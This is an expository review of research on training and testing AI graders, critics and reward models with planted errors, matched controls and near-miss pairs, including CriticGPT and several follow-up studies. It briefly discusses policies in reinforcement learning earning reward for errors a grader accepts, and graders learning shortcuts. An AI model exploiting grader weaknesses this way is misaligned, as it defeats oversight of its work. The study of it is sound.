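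Sanayei and colleagues used matched controls to test graders of AI agents. They built 637 pairs of records, 49 for each of 13 kinds of fault, with the faulty record and its control drawn from the same episode of an agent's work. For a few kinds of fault, the control has a comparable edit. In one such case, the researchers added a sentence to both final responses claiming that the agent took some action, which is true only in the control. In another, both responses deny that the agent sent anything to outsiders, but the faulty record contains such a message. For most of the other faults, the control is the unedited record, so these pairs show whether a grader raises false alarms but cannot rule out that it detected the edit rather than the fault. That matters less in a test than in training, where a grader would have many chances to learn what an edit looks like.

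The researchers also screened out planted faults that did not create a real error. For example, if an agent had looked up the same account twice, it would still be true that the agent looked it up after one lookup was deleted. They scored each grader by its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. For 12 of the 13 kinds of fault, the correct verdicts on the faulty record and its control are opposite, so a grader that always gives the same verdict scores zero on them.

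The researchers' own grader, Sauron, detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the controls. Autorubric, a grader that by default reads only the agent's final response, detected 51% of the faults but raised false alarms on 68% of the controls, so its detection rate alone overstates its performance. When given the full record of the agent's actions, it detected 84% of the faults and raised false alarms on 13% of the controls.

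Xin tried a related control in training. One small model trained on the original multiple-choice questions, and another trained on a version in which every option, right or wrong, had been reworded in the same way. In code, only the variable names, formatting and comments were changed, because a free paraphrase might have fixed the planted bug. The model trained on the original questions showed no greater reliance on signs of authorship than the other. But both models were trained to answer questions rather than to grade answers, and training lasted only 60 steps. Both scored 30% or less on the original four-option questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they may not have had time to learn a shortcut.

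### Training on planted errors

Chi and Wang trained process reward models on their corrupted chains and used them to choose among eight attempts at each logic problem. Average accuracy rose from 52.8% with an untrained Llama 3.1 8B as the grader to 59.1% with the trained version, and from 56.7% to 61.5% with Qwen 2.5 7B. The best comparison graders, trained on other data, reached 57.5% and 61.0%. The planted errors therefore seem useful, but their advantage over other training data was small.

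Performance on mathematics improved proportionally more, but from a very low starting point. The Llama model's average F1 score on ProcessBench rose from 4.1 before training to 10.0 after training on 5,000 examples and 19.2 after 20,000, although none of the examples was a mathematical solution. Even the highest score is poor, and the comparison with an untrained model does not show how much of the gain came from the errors themselves rather than from practice at the task.

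Wang and colleagues at Meta showed in 2024 that planted errors could train a general judge without human labels. They took 20,582 reasoning questions from a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. For each question, a model wrote an ordinary answer and a good answer to an altered version of the question. A judge compared the two answers 15 times, in random order, writing out its reasoning each time. The researchers kept one of the judge's responses that favoured the ordinary answer, and discarded the question if there was none.

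They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B on the judgments they had kept. The improved judge then produced new judgments, which they used to train a fresh copy of the original model, and so on for five rounds. The filter is weak, because a judge that guessed at random would favour the ordinary answer at least once in 15 tries for all but about 1 pair in 33,000. So it mainly removes pairs on which the judge consistently disagrees with the label. Some of these are mislabelled, and others are too hard for the current judge.

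On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one is known to be better, the judge's accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.9% after one round of training and 88.3% after five. GPT-4 scored 84.3%. The largest gain was on difficult chat questions, from 58.9% to 84.2%, while accuracy on easy ones fell from 97.6% to 96.6%. On another benchmark, MT-Bench, the judge's agreement with human preferences rose only slightly, from 77.8% to 78.9%.

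With human-rated answer pairs, the same training procedure gave 85.6% on RewardBench after one round and 87.0% after four. The planted pairs gave 83.9% and 87.7%, so they were about as useful as human ratings and needed no human raters.

How the researchers made the bad answers also mattered. When they asked a model directly for a bad answer to the original question, the trained judge scored 80.7%. It scored 83.8% when they instead used good answers to altered questions. This may be because a good answer to the wrong question is as fluent and well organised as the answer it is compared with, so the judge has to check whether it answers the original question.

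They also tested natural errors by sampling many answers to grade-school mathematics problems and pairing right ones with wrong ones. After one round of training on these pairs, the judge scored 83.0% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, slightly above the 81.6% it scored with planted errors. But over the whole benchmark it scored lower, at 79.3% against 83.5%. The natural errors came only from mathematics and the planted ones from a wide range of questions, so the difference may have more to do with subject matter than with the origin of the errors.

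### From planted tests to CriticGPT

CriticGPT's closest forerunner used planted errors for testing. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a critic trained at OpenAI to imitate people's critiques of summaries. People looked for faults in summaries with or without the critic's suggestions. Those with suggestions reported more faults, but this may be because they accepted false ones.

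The researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-notice flaw and record what it was. Reviewers found the recorded flaw 45% of the time with the critic's help and 27% without it. The summary writers judged the reviewers' critiques valid about equally often, 71% with help and 73% without.

McAleese and colleagues (2024) made planted errors the main source of training data for CriticGPT. Training began with contractors adding subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and describing each bug as though they had found it in a code review. They also ran an existing critic on the code three times, and the critic was supposed to miss the bug at least once. The researchers did not strictly enforce this requirement, and it was lenient anyway. A critic with an 80% chance of catching a bug on each try would still miss it at least once in three tries 49% of the time. Even so, the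 bugs became noticeably subtler.

The same contractor then ranked four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one consisting of the contractor's own notes on the bug. The contractor also rated whether each critique caught the bug, missed other serious problems, or contained trivial or invented ones. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings and used it to train the critic by reinforcement learning. They then added a search that generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose among them by the reward model's score plus a bonus for each passage the critique highlighted. A larger bonus produced critiques that missed less but contained more invented bugs.

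On planted bugs, raters preferred the critic's comments to those of human reviewers more than 80% of the time. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of these bugs than the reviewers did, although the reviewers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. The researchers think the reviewers missed more bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, but also because they lacked some relevant knowledge, such as familiarity with a particular Python library. They estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match CriticGPT on planted bugs, even when CriticGPT runs without its search. They got this figure by extending a trend across smaller models, a method they call naive.

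On natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) attributes this partly to fewer trivial complaints and invented problems. But without the search, CriticGPT could be less thorough than ChatGPT on these bugs. It had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted ones, and ChatGPT had also had much more training. Even without the search, CriticGPT missed fewer problems on natural bugs and made fewer spurious comments than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. This is better than the result in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, where practice on planted errors did little to help models correct their own.

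CriticGPT also found problems outside code. McAleese and colleagues ran it on many ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second contractor gave supposedly flawless answers ratings that low only 6% of the time.

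The gap between 24% and 6% probably overstates how much the critiques helped. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which may have been worse than average. Some contractors may also have believed false criticisms.

In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem would pass its tests, and they could not run the code. An early critic made no significant difference to their accuracy. The researchers had sampled many attempts at each problem to find solutions that passed, but they gave the critic only one attempt at a critique.

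### More errors, or known errors?

McAleese and colleagues' most important test of whether planted bugs help was to train critics without them. These critics, trained only on rankings for unmodified code, did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. GPT-4 scored them automatically, and the paper includes no human evaluation of these critics.

The researchers suspect this happened because contractors ranked critiques less consistently when they had no known bug to judge them by. A long, confident critique can seem better than a short one until the rater knows that only the short one mentions the real bug. A more obvious explanation is that the critics had seen too few errors, since many of ChatGPT's answers contain no serious bug and so give a critic less practice at finding one.

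Inconsistent rankings weaken the reward model. Suppose raters choose the truly better of two critiques with probability a. The average pairwise loss is then

L = −a log σ(m) − (1 − a) log σ(−m)

which is lowest when σ(m) = a, or m = log(a / (1 − a)). If raters choose correctly 90% of the time, the best margin is 2.20. If they do so 60% of the time, it is only 0.41, so the reward model gives the critic much less reason to prefer the better critique. A limited number of such noisy rankings may not even be enough to learn which features make a critique better.

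The researchers' agreement data fit this explanation. Contractors agreed more on whether a critique had caught the known bug than on whether it was thorough or whether it raised trivial or invented problems. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the code was an unmodified answer with a low rating, but agreed much more when the code contained a planted bug with a description.

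However, the experiment does not show why the planted bugs mattered so much to CriticGPT, because leaving them out changed several things at once. The critic saw fewer errors, and the raters no longer had reference bugs. Dropping the edited code may also have removed more than half of the training set, since the token counts in the paper imply about 7,300 edited pieces of code and 5,700 unedited ones.

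A cleaner test would keep the planted bugs but have contractors rank the critiques without knowing what the bugs were. If the resulting critic were as good as CriticGPT, the benefit would probably come from exposure to more errors. If it were much worse, the benefit would come from the contractors knowing what the bugs were. In that case, natural bugs could work equally well once a failing test or an earlier reviewer had located them, and planting bugs would mainly be an easy way to know where they are.

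How much the error's location matters also depends on the kind of grader. Wang and colleagues' judge learned only which of two answers was worse, so nobody needed to mark the flaw for it to improve. A process reward model learns from labels that show where the error is, and even strong models can have trouble supplying them. Chi and Wang tested several general models on 100 of their synthetic chains. Gemini 3.1, the best of them, scored 94.1% at classifying steps as valid or invalid but found the first invalid step in only 82.5% of chains. For GPT-4o, the figures were 47.9% and 16.0%.

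Recording where each error was planted lets a program roughly check a critic's comments. *When Does a Second Model Help?* compares each comment with the planted errors and gives 3 points for the right line, 1 point for a line within five of it, up to 4 points for shared keywords and 1 point for the right type of error. A comment needs 2 points to count as a detection, so one that names the right line passes even if it describes the wrong fault.

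## Do planted errors teach a grader to find real ones?

CriticGPT's training on planted bugs also improved its performance on natural ones. In other experiments, training on planted errors worked much less well, even when they closely resembled the natural ones.

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* tested whether planted errors could teach models to notice and fix their own mistakes without reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of computation. The researchers borrowed the idea from self-driving cars. One driving model trained only on correct driving gradually drifted on the road until it straddled the edge of its lane. Its developers reduced the problem by randomly shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the model to steer back.

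### Planting errors in a model's own reasoning

The researchers took correct step-by-step solutions and replaced one step with three: a wrong version of the step, the phrase "AH! I MADE A MISTAKE" and the original correct step. In one example, a model multiplying 1234 by 5678 has to add 9872 and 86380, which makes 96252. The altered solution gives 106252, followed by the phrase and then 96252.

Training a model to predict all of this text would also teach it to make the error. The researchers therefore masked the loss on the wrong step. If x is the text before the error, e the wrong step, a the announcement and s the correct step, each planted error adds

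−log P(a | x, e) − log P(s | x, e, a)

to the loss. There is no −log P(e | x) term, so the model reads the wrong step but gets no reward for producing it.

The researchers trained three small models (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B) on a mix of solutions, of which 80% were correct and 20% had one to four errors in random places. They trained a second copy of each model on correct solutions only. The tasks were four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku puzzles that a player can solve by repeatedly filling a cell that has only one possible number.

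To choose realistic errors for multiplication, the researchers inspected the mistakes of models trained on correct solutions. Half of the errors they planted in additions involved a carry, and the rest changed the result by a small amount or replaced one or two digits. To test how well the planted errors covered the models' natural ones, they took 100 of each model's solutions that contained a natural error, cut each one off just before the error, and generated 10,000 planted errors for the next step. At least one planted error matched the natural error exactly in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 99.0% for gemma-3 and 96.0% for Llama-3.2.

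In the main test, a trained model had to continue a solution that stopped right after its first error. The model was counted as recognising the error if its next step flagged a mistake, and as correcting it if the step after that was right. The natural errors came from the copy of the model trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
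|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Qwen2.5 still recognised most natural errors in multiplication, but the share it corrected fell from 99% to 40%. When it failed to correct an error, it repeated the same error a quarter of the time. Training on planted errors raised final-answer accuracy by less than 5 percentage points in multiplication. In Sudoku, it raised accuracy by about 10 points for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 but not at all for gemma-3.

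### Why coverage was not enough

The researchers' explanation is that the model's natural errors depend on their context, occurring where its own reasoning goes wrong. The program instead plants errors at random places, including many where the model would have had no difficulty.

Suppose a model gets 95 of every 100 steps right and learns to find errors by redoing each step and comparing the results. It will catch about 95% of the errors planted at random steps. But it will catch few of its own errors, because it will usually make the same mistake again. For example, a model that undoes a 20% discount by adding 20% will get 14.40 for the ticket problem every time it checks.

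The repeated mistakes fit this account, though the researchers leave open how the models recognised errors. They suggest that a model may announce an error and still consider the same wrong step the most likely one. They also wondered whether multiplication was a poor test, since checking an addition is about as hard as doing it, so they added Sudoku, where checking a move against the rules is much easier than finding one. But Qwen2.5's recognition of natural errors fell even further in Sudoku, so the difficulty of checking cannot be the whole explanation.

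Coverage is also a generous measure, because an error counts as covered even if the program produces it only once in 10,000 attempts. Gemma-3 had the highest coverage but recognised 20% of its natural errors in multiplication, while Qwen2.5 had the lowest and recognised 78%. How often the program produces each error may matter more, although two models are too few to establish a pattern. The program gave the exact natural error a probability above 15% in 70% of Qwen2.5's solutions, compared with 30% of Gemma-3's.

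A language model might plant more realistic errors than a rule can, but in the researchers' early attempts the model often wrote in the text that it was making a mistake, or made one that looked unnatural.

### Does the result apply to separate graders?

A separate grader has some advantages over these models, which were continuing their own kind of reasoning. It may catch errors that the policy misses, so a grader that can solve the ticket problem could reject 14.40 even though the policy accepts it. It can reject an answer without being able to correct it. It also usually sees the whole solution, and a later step may expose the error. The fall from 94% to 8% is therefore a poor guide to how a large, separate grader would perform.

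A grader can do well on realistic planted errors and still miss natural ones. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) found this with graders that looked for bugs in Python code, in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*. They trained a classifier on functions, half of them correct and half with a planted bug that used the wrong variable. It was nearly perfect on new examples made in the same way.

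The researchers then replaced the planted bugs in the test with bugs of the same type that programmers had made and later fixed. The classifier's detection rate fell by 56%, while the share of its warnings that were right fell by only 7%. When they also added a lot of bug-free code to imitate real software, only 3% of its warnings were right. That last drop happened because bugs are rare in real software, not because of how the training bugs were made.

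He and colleagues addressed this by training bug detectors in two phases. For wrong-variable bugs, the first phase used 147,409 functions with planted bugs and the same number without bugs. The second used only 626 functions with real bugs, along with 118,888 bug-free ones. The detectors did better than those trained on either phase alone or on both sets mixed together, so planted errors were useful preparation for real ones, though a poor substitute. The real bugs may not account for all of the improvement, because the second phase also taught the detectors that bugs are rare.

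### Stronger models make less obvious errors

Even a grader trained on natural errors may fall behind if the model it grades improves and starts to make different errors. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of 15 language models on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and everyday-language reasoning. Each model solved problems and graded the answers of all 15, without a correct solution to compare them with.

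Strong models tend to fail on harder problems than weak ones do, which could distort the comparison. The researchers therefore measured detection rates only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, using one wrong answer per problem from each model. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B detected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a stronger model. Nearly all the graders, including models that reason at length before giving a verdict, were worse at detecting stronger models' errors. The graders still accepted most correct answers.

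In one example of this, two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the problem asks for the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick 2 (1 chance in 36) or both pick odd primes (25 in 36), so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but also counted the odd sums, and concluded that the sum is always even. When Qwen2.5-72B graded this answer, it spotted the contradiction and worked out the right answer. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2, and its later steps were consistent with that omission and gave 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this answer, although it had solved the same problem when grading the other one.

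The researchers had another model check 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers. These superficial faults became less common as the models writing the answers became stronger. A rule that plants wrong digits may therefore train a grader to find the kind of error that a strong model seldom makes.

Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of the difference in detection rates. If a problem's key is wrong, every model will seem to fail that problem, so the researchers' filter will keep it. A strong model is more likely to have answered such a problem correctly, so a good grader would accept more of the strong model's supposed errors.

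*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in graders and answer-checking programs, and cites the fall from 0.68 to 0.17 as evidence that a grader's errors may change as the policy improves during reinforcement learning. But Zhou and colleagues measured those figures on two finished models from different families, not on earlier and later versions of one policy. Their grader was also a prompted general model, so the result does not show how a grader trained on planted errors would do.

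Gupta and Joshi acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from outside reinforcement learning. They cite a study in which a process reward model lost accuracy as the policy trained. The effect could be stronger in reinforcement learning, where the policy earns a reward for any error the grader accepts. They recommend measuring a grader's error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training.

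### Using correct solutions to explain natural errors

Developers can collect errors that the current policy makes by sampling its answers, but these errors come without explanations. Developers can check a solution against a known final answer to learn that it is wrong, but not where it went wrong. A model asked to find the mistake may approve the solution instead.

*Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by showing the critic a correct solution while it writes its own training data. The method, SCRIT, starts with 452,000 mathematics problems, with solutions from seven models. The researchers kept problems with at least one right and one wrong solution, leaving 665,000 solutions to critique, half of them wrong.

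The critic, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, first read a correct solution and noted the main ideas and likely pitfalls. It then worked through a different solution step by step, stopped at the first error it found, gave a verdict and wrote a corrected solution. When that solution was correct, the critic compared it with another correct one.

The same model then checked each corrected solution without the reference, and the researchers discarded the critique if the correction failed. This helped remove critiques that marked every step correct but the final answer wrong, a sign that the critic had detected the mismatch with the reference answer without finding the error. About 51% of the critiques passed overall, including 92% for a set of grade-school problems and 27% for olympiad problems.

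The researchers trained the model on 170,000 of the remaining critiques, leaving out the reference solutions so that it would learn to work without them. The share of wrong solutions that it successfully critiqued and corrected rose from 39.7% to 50.0%. Its success rate rose from 57.7% to 62.1% on a mixture of right and wrong solutions, but only from 61.7% to 62.9% on its own solutions. Its average F1 score for locating errors rose from 37.8 to 45.0, under a rule that also required a valid correction but allowed it to be one step off.

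Tang and colleagues also tested planted errors on the same problems. In this version, the model inserted a bug into a correct solution and then critiqued the result. The table gives the average success rate at critiquing and correcting solutions across the three tests:

| Training data | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 53.0% |
| Planted errors | 49.0% |
| Natural errors, no reference solution | 55.1% |
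| Natural errors, with a reference solution | 58.3% |

Training on planted errors made the critic worse than it was with no training. The planted bugs were simple and repetitive, mostly basic arithmetic mistakes and confused variables. Training on natural errors worked better even without a reference solution, so the reference explained at most only part of the difference. However, the experiment tested only one way to plant errors. A model wrote these bugs, while the bugs in CriticGPT's training data came from people who were trying to make them hard to find.

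Which model had made the natural errors mattered less. In smaller tests with 10,000 critiques, the researchers trained the critic on solutions from one of the seven models at a time. Its success rate was between 55.9% and 56.5%, compared with 56.8% when it trained on solutions from all seven. This suggests that a critic does not always need errors from the exact model it will grade. But the scores are averages over all the test solutions, so they could hide a weakness on errors from stronger models.

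In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used a policy's own errors. They trained the policy on mathematics by reinforcement learning and saved its solutions throughout, so the errors came from many stages of training. A small general model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, critiqued each solution. It could see the correct solution but was told not to mention it. The researchers kept only the critiques whose verdicts matched the known result. They trained a grader to imitate these critiques, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for correct verdicts.

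At test time, the policy wrote 16 solutions to each problem and the grader wrote 16 critiques of each solution. Each solution then counted as a vote for its final answer, with more weight if more of its critiques judged it correct. The table compares this with simply choosing the most common answer:

| Method | Accuracy, 1.5-billion-parameter policy | Accuracy, 7-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
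| Most common answer | 55.7% | 61.8% |
| Grader trained on critiques only | 55.5% | 62.2% |
| Grader after reinforcement learning | 58.2% | 63.0% |

Imitating critiques therefore made little difference to accuracy by itself. It was still a necessary first step, because the original model could hardly write a usable critique, which left reinforcement learning little to improve. The experiment did not include planted errors, so it cannot show whether they would have worked equally well.

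A critique could also reach the correct verdict but explain it incorrectly. When people checked two samples of 30 critiques each that had passed the filter, they judged 80% of one sample and 77% of the other accurate.

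## Do near misses teach more than obvious mistakes?

The planted bugs that made Tang and colleagues' critic worse were mostly simple. Subtler errors might have taught it more. The idea that a learner gains most from bad examples that are almost good goes back to Patrick Winston. His 1970 doctoral thesis at MIT, which became a book chapter in 1975, described a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from scenes built with children's blocks.

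### Winston's arch

The program turned each scene into a network of objects and relations, such as one block supporting or touching another. Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, describe how it learned from four scenes:

| Scene | Teacher's label | What the program learned |
|---|---|---|
| A block lying across two upright blocks | Arch | A first description |
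| The same, but with the uprights touching | Not an arch | The uprights must not touch |
| The uprights do not support the other block | Not an arch | The uprights must support the top block |
| A wedge on top in place of the brick | Arch | The top block can be any prism |

The second and third scenes are near misses. Each differs from an arch in one kind of relation, so the program could identify which relation mattered. A random heap of blocks differs from an arch in so many ways that the program could not have determined which difference to act on. In *Lecture 15* of a later MIT course, Winston pointed out that near misses always make the program's description narrower, while further examples of arches always make it broader.

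The method relied heavily on the teacher, who had to pick out the near misses and know how the program represented a scene, as McLure, Friedman and Forbus (2015) note in *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses*. Their own program finds near misses by searching its past examples for one that closely resembles the new example but has a different label. On 60 map regions, such as bays and peninsulas, its best accuracy was 77%, compared with 62% for a version that did not use near misses. Both versions learned from the same regions, so the gain came from the comparisons, though 60 regions is a small test.

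### Editing a text to change its label

Modern classifiers, which learn numerical weights instead of explicit rules, can also learn from pairs of similar examples. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. In one review, a worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and 3 stars to 8. The two versions share a subject, a genre and most of their wording, so a classifier can't use these to tell which version is positive.

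A small neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of new original reviews correctly, but only 55.7% of edited ones. After training on both kinds, it scored 81.7% on original reviews and 92.0% on edited ones. Part of the improvement may have come from the extra training data.

The workers also edited pairs of sentences for natural language inference, a task in which a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The answer depends on the premise, but after training on the original pairs, a classifier that saw only the hypothesis was still right 69% of the time because it had learned patterns in how people wrote the hypotheses. Kaushik and colleagues then added the edited pairs, in which the same hypothesis could have different labels. After training on the combined data, a classifier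 that saw only the hypothesis did little better than guessing.

A grader could learn a similar shortcut, judging answers without reading the question. Training it on both the discount and price-rise versions of the ticket question would discourage this, because 14.40 is the right answer to only one of them.

### Why the loss favours hard pairs

The pairwise loss, L = −log σ(m), also favours hard pairs, because it flattens out as the margin m grows. Its slope is

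dL/dm = −σ(−m)

The quantity σ(−m) is the probability that the grader assigns to the wrong order. It also determines how hard the pair pushes on the grader's parameters during training:

| Margin | Size of the push |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.119 |
| 0.1 | 0.475 |
| −1 | 0.731 |

A pair with a margin of 0.1 pushes about 26 times as hard as a pair with a margin of 4.

The direction of the push matters as well as its size. Suppose a grader scores answers to the ticket problem by adding up four weights, one for each feature that the answer has:

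| Answer | Shows working | Plausible price | Correct arithmetic | Percentage of the right price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8p = 12, so p = 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% of 12 is 2.40, so 12 + 2.40 = 14.40 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8p = 12, so p = 16 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 120, with no working | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If x⁺ and x⁻ are the rows for the better and worse answers, each training step changes the weights in proportion to

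σ(−m) × (x⁺ − x⁻)

Suppose all the weights start at zero and the grader trains only on 15 against 120. The two rows differ in every column, so all four weights rise together. When each weight reaches 1, the margin is 4 and further training on the pair barely changes the weights. The grader has learned that good answers show working and give plausible prices. This is true but doesn't help much with 14.40, which scores 3, just one point below the correct solution.

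The pair 15 against 14.40 now has a margin of 1 and a push of 0.27, about 15 times the first pair's push. The two rows differ only in the last column, so the push changes only the weight for taking the percentage of the right price. No amount of training on the first pair could have singled out that weight.

How far an example pushes the grader depends on whether it is a hard negative, meaning a flawed answer that the current grader tends to accept. The direction of the push depends on whether the example is a near miss. An answer can be one without being the other. If a grader's scores rise with length, a long, confident answer full of mistakes is a hard negative, but it may have little in common with a good answer. An otherwise correct solution that ends in "p = −15" is a near miss that most graders would easily reject.

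Pointwise training also gives more weight to hard negatives, because a flawed answer pushes the grader's score down in proportion to q, the grader's estimate that the answer is correct. But single answers to different questions differ in many ways besides correctness, and these differences don't cancel out as the shared features of a matched pair do.

### Adding pairs to a pointwise judge

In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues at Huawei (2026) tested whether matched pairs help a judge that grades only one answer at a time. They began with roughly 400 to 700 labelled answers for each of six criteria, such as whether an answer is correct or contains criminal content. For each answer, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a second answer to the same question, meant to have the opposite label. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, then compared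 the two answers in both orders. The researchers kept the pair only if both comparisons agreed with the original label. If not, DeepSeek-V3.2 tried again, up to a limited number of times. Between 85% and 99% of the original answers were in an accepted pair.

They trained a separate version of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, for each criterion. Some training examples asked it to judge a single answer, and others asked which of two answers met the criterion. In both cases the model learned to write its reasons before its verdict. At test time it saw only single answers. The scores below are macro-F1, which calculates an F1 score from precision and recall for each of the two labels and averages them:

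| Criterion | Untrained | Single answers only | Pairs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads as human-written | 64.0 | 71.0 | 64.7 | 74.2 |
| No criminal content | 67.5 | 89.4 | 68.3 | 91.3 |
| No harmful content | 76.4 | 88.6 | 79.7 | 89.6 |
| No invented facts | 88.7 | 94.9 | 90.8 | 99.6 |
| Faithful tool use | 71.6 | 88.8 | 70.4 | 89.9 |
| Correctness | 78.5 | 94.5 | 81.6 | 97.7 |
| Average | 74.5 | 87.9 | 75.9 | 90.4 |

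Adding pairs to the single answers used in training raised the average by 2.5 points, but training on pairs alone gave almost no improvement over the untrained model. One reason is that pairs teach a judge to rank answers, not where to set the threshold for passing. The judge trained only on pairs had also never been trained on single answers, the only kind in the test. It might have done better at best-of-N, but the researchers did not test this.

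They explain the success of joint training in terms of curvature, which is how sharply a loss rises when a parameter moves away from its best value. Suppose two answers have the same length and topic but only one meets the criterion. If the judge becomes more sensitive to length, both scores change equally, so the pairwise loss stays the same and is flat in that direction. The loss is steep in the directions that affect how the judge responds to the criterion.

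In joint training, each loss influences a parameter in proportion to its curvature. With equal numbers of single answers and pairs, and considering one parameter at a time, the best joint value is roughly

θ = (h₁θ₁ + h₂θ₂) / (h₁ + h₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the best values for single answers and for pairs, and h₁ and h₂ are the curvatures of the two losses. For a parameter that sets the passing threshold, h₁ might be 9 and h₂ 0. Then θ = θ₁, and the pairs have no influence. For a parameter that controls the response to the criterion, h₁ might be 1 and h₂ 9, which puts θ nine-tenths of the way from θ₁ to θ₂. The pairs therefore have the most influence on the parameters they are most informative about.

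An alternative method trains one model on single answers and another on pairs, then averages their parameters. This moves every parameter by the same fraction, whatever the curvature. Its best average score was 86.6, lower than the score from training on single answers alone. The result fits the explanation, but Zangooei and colleagues did not measure the curvatures.

### Was it the nearness that helped?

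The experiment is weaker evidence for near misses than for pairs in general. Joint training used about twice as many examples as training on single answers, and the researchers did not compare the two using equal numbers of examples. They also trained each version only once, so some of the 2.5 points could be due to chance.

Not all the pairs were close, either. In the paper's worked example, someone asks how to pickpocket a stranger. The original answer, labelled harmful, reads like the rules of a game and says that the thief must be within 10 feet of the victim. The model-written alternative is a refusal that offers advice on personal safety. The two differ in tone, length and content, so a judge could tell them apart by learning to recognise refusals. The researchers did not compare close pairs with distant ones.

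The comparison in *Self-Taught Evaluators* comes closer to testing this. The judge learned more from fluent answers to altered questions than from answers a model wrote to be deliberately bad. But the two sets may have differed in other ways besides how close they were to good answers.

The jointly trained judge also beat three much larger models, the best of which, Gemini 3.6 Flash, averaged 78.6. But those models received only a prompt, with no training on each dataset's standard for passing. Training Qwen3-8B on single answers alone put it 9.3 points ahead of Gemini, so the pairs account for only 2.5 points of the final 11.8-point lead. GPT 5.6 scored just 35.9 on judging whether an answer reads as human-written, a task whose labels came from a vote of five language models. It may have applied a different standard rather than failed to notice the relevant features.

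### Convincing wrong answers

Developers can also look for hard negatives among natural errors. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI needed people to label individual steps in model-written solutions. This was expensive, so they prioritised convincing wrong answers, which were solutions that the current grader scored highly but that reached a wrong final answer. The grader was certainly wrong about something in each of these, so the labels were likely to be useful.

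The researchers tested this choice in a smaller experiment, with a large grader supplying the labels in place of people. A small grader scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. The researchers then built a training set in which 80% of the solutions were the wrong answers it rated most convincing, and 20% were the most convincing of the rest, right or wrong. They estimated that choosing solutions at random would take about 2.6 times as much labelled data to get the same result. The wrong answers were hard negatives but not necessarily near misses, because the researchers did not match them with similar correct solutions.

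Near misses are also useful for testing graders. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of records of AI agents at work. Each record includes the user's requests, the agent's messages and its use of tools such as search functions. Most records are natural attempts, but some are near misses that a model made from highly rated ones by changing only the agent's messages, not the tool calls or their results. For example, the agent in an edited record might keep to a budget that the user had since changed.

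Qwen-Plus, the most accurate grader tested, chose the better record 70% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 scored 46% on the hardest planning tasks with several rounds of conversation. Newer models may do better. These low scores do not show how much harder the near misses were, because the main results combine close pairs with pairs that differ greatly in quality, and long records were also difficult to judge.

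The ability to choose between these records seems to be useful elsewhere. In a separate test of tool use, some of the same graders picked one of four attempts at each task. Qwen-Plus's choices raised the score from 48.7 to 55.1, while those of a small Llama model that had scored close to chance on Plan-RewardBench raised it only to 49.4. Perfect choices would have raised it to 61.5.

### What a near miss leaves out

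A near miss teaches the grader only about the difference it contains. Suppose the grader in the four-feature example had started from zero and trained only on the correct solution, 15, against the near miss, 14.40. It would put all its weight on taking the percentage of the right price. It would give "0.8p = 12, so p = 16" the same score as the correct solution, because it had learned nothing about arithmetic. The grader trained on the obvious mistake would score the correct solution one point higher.

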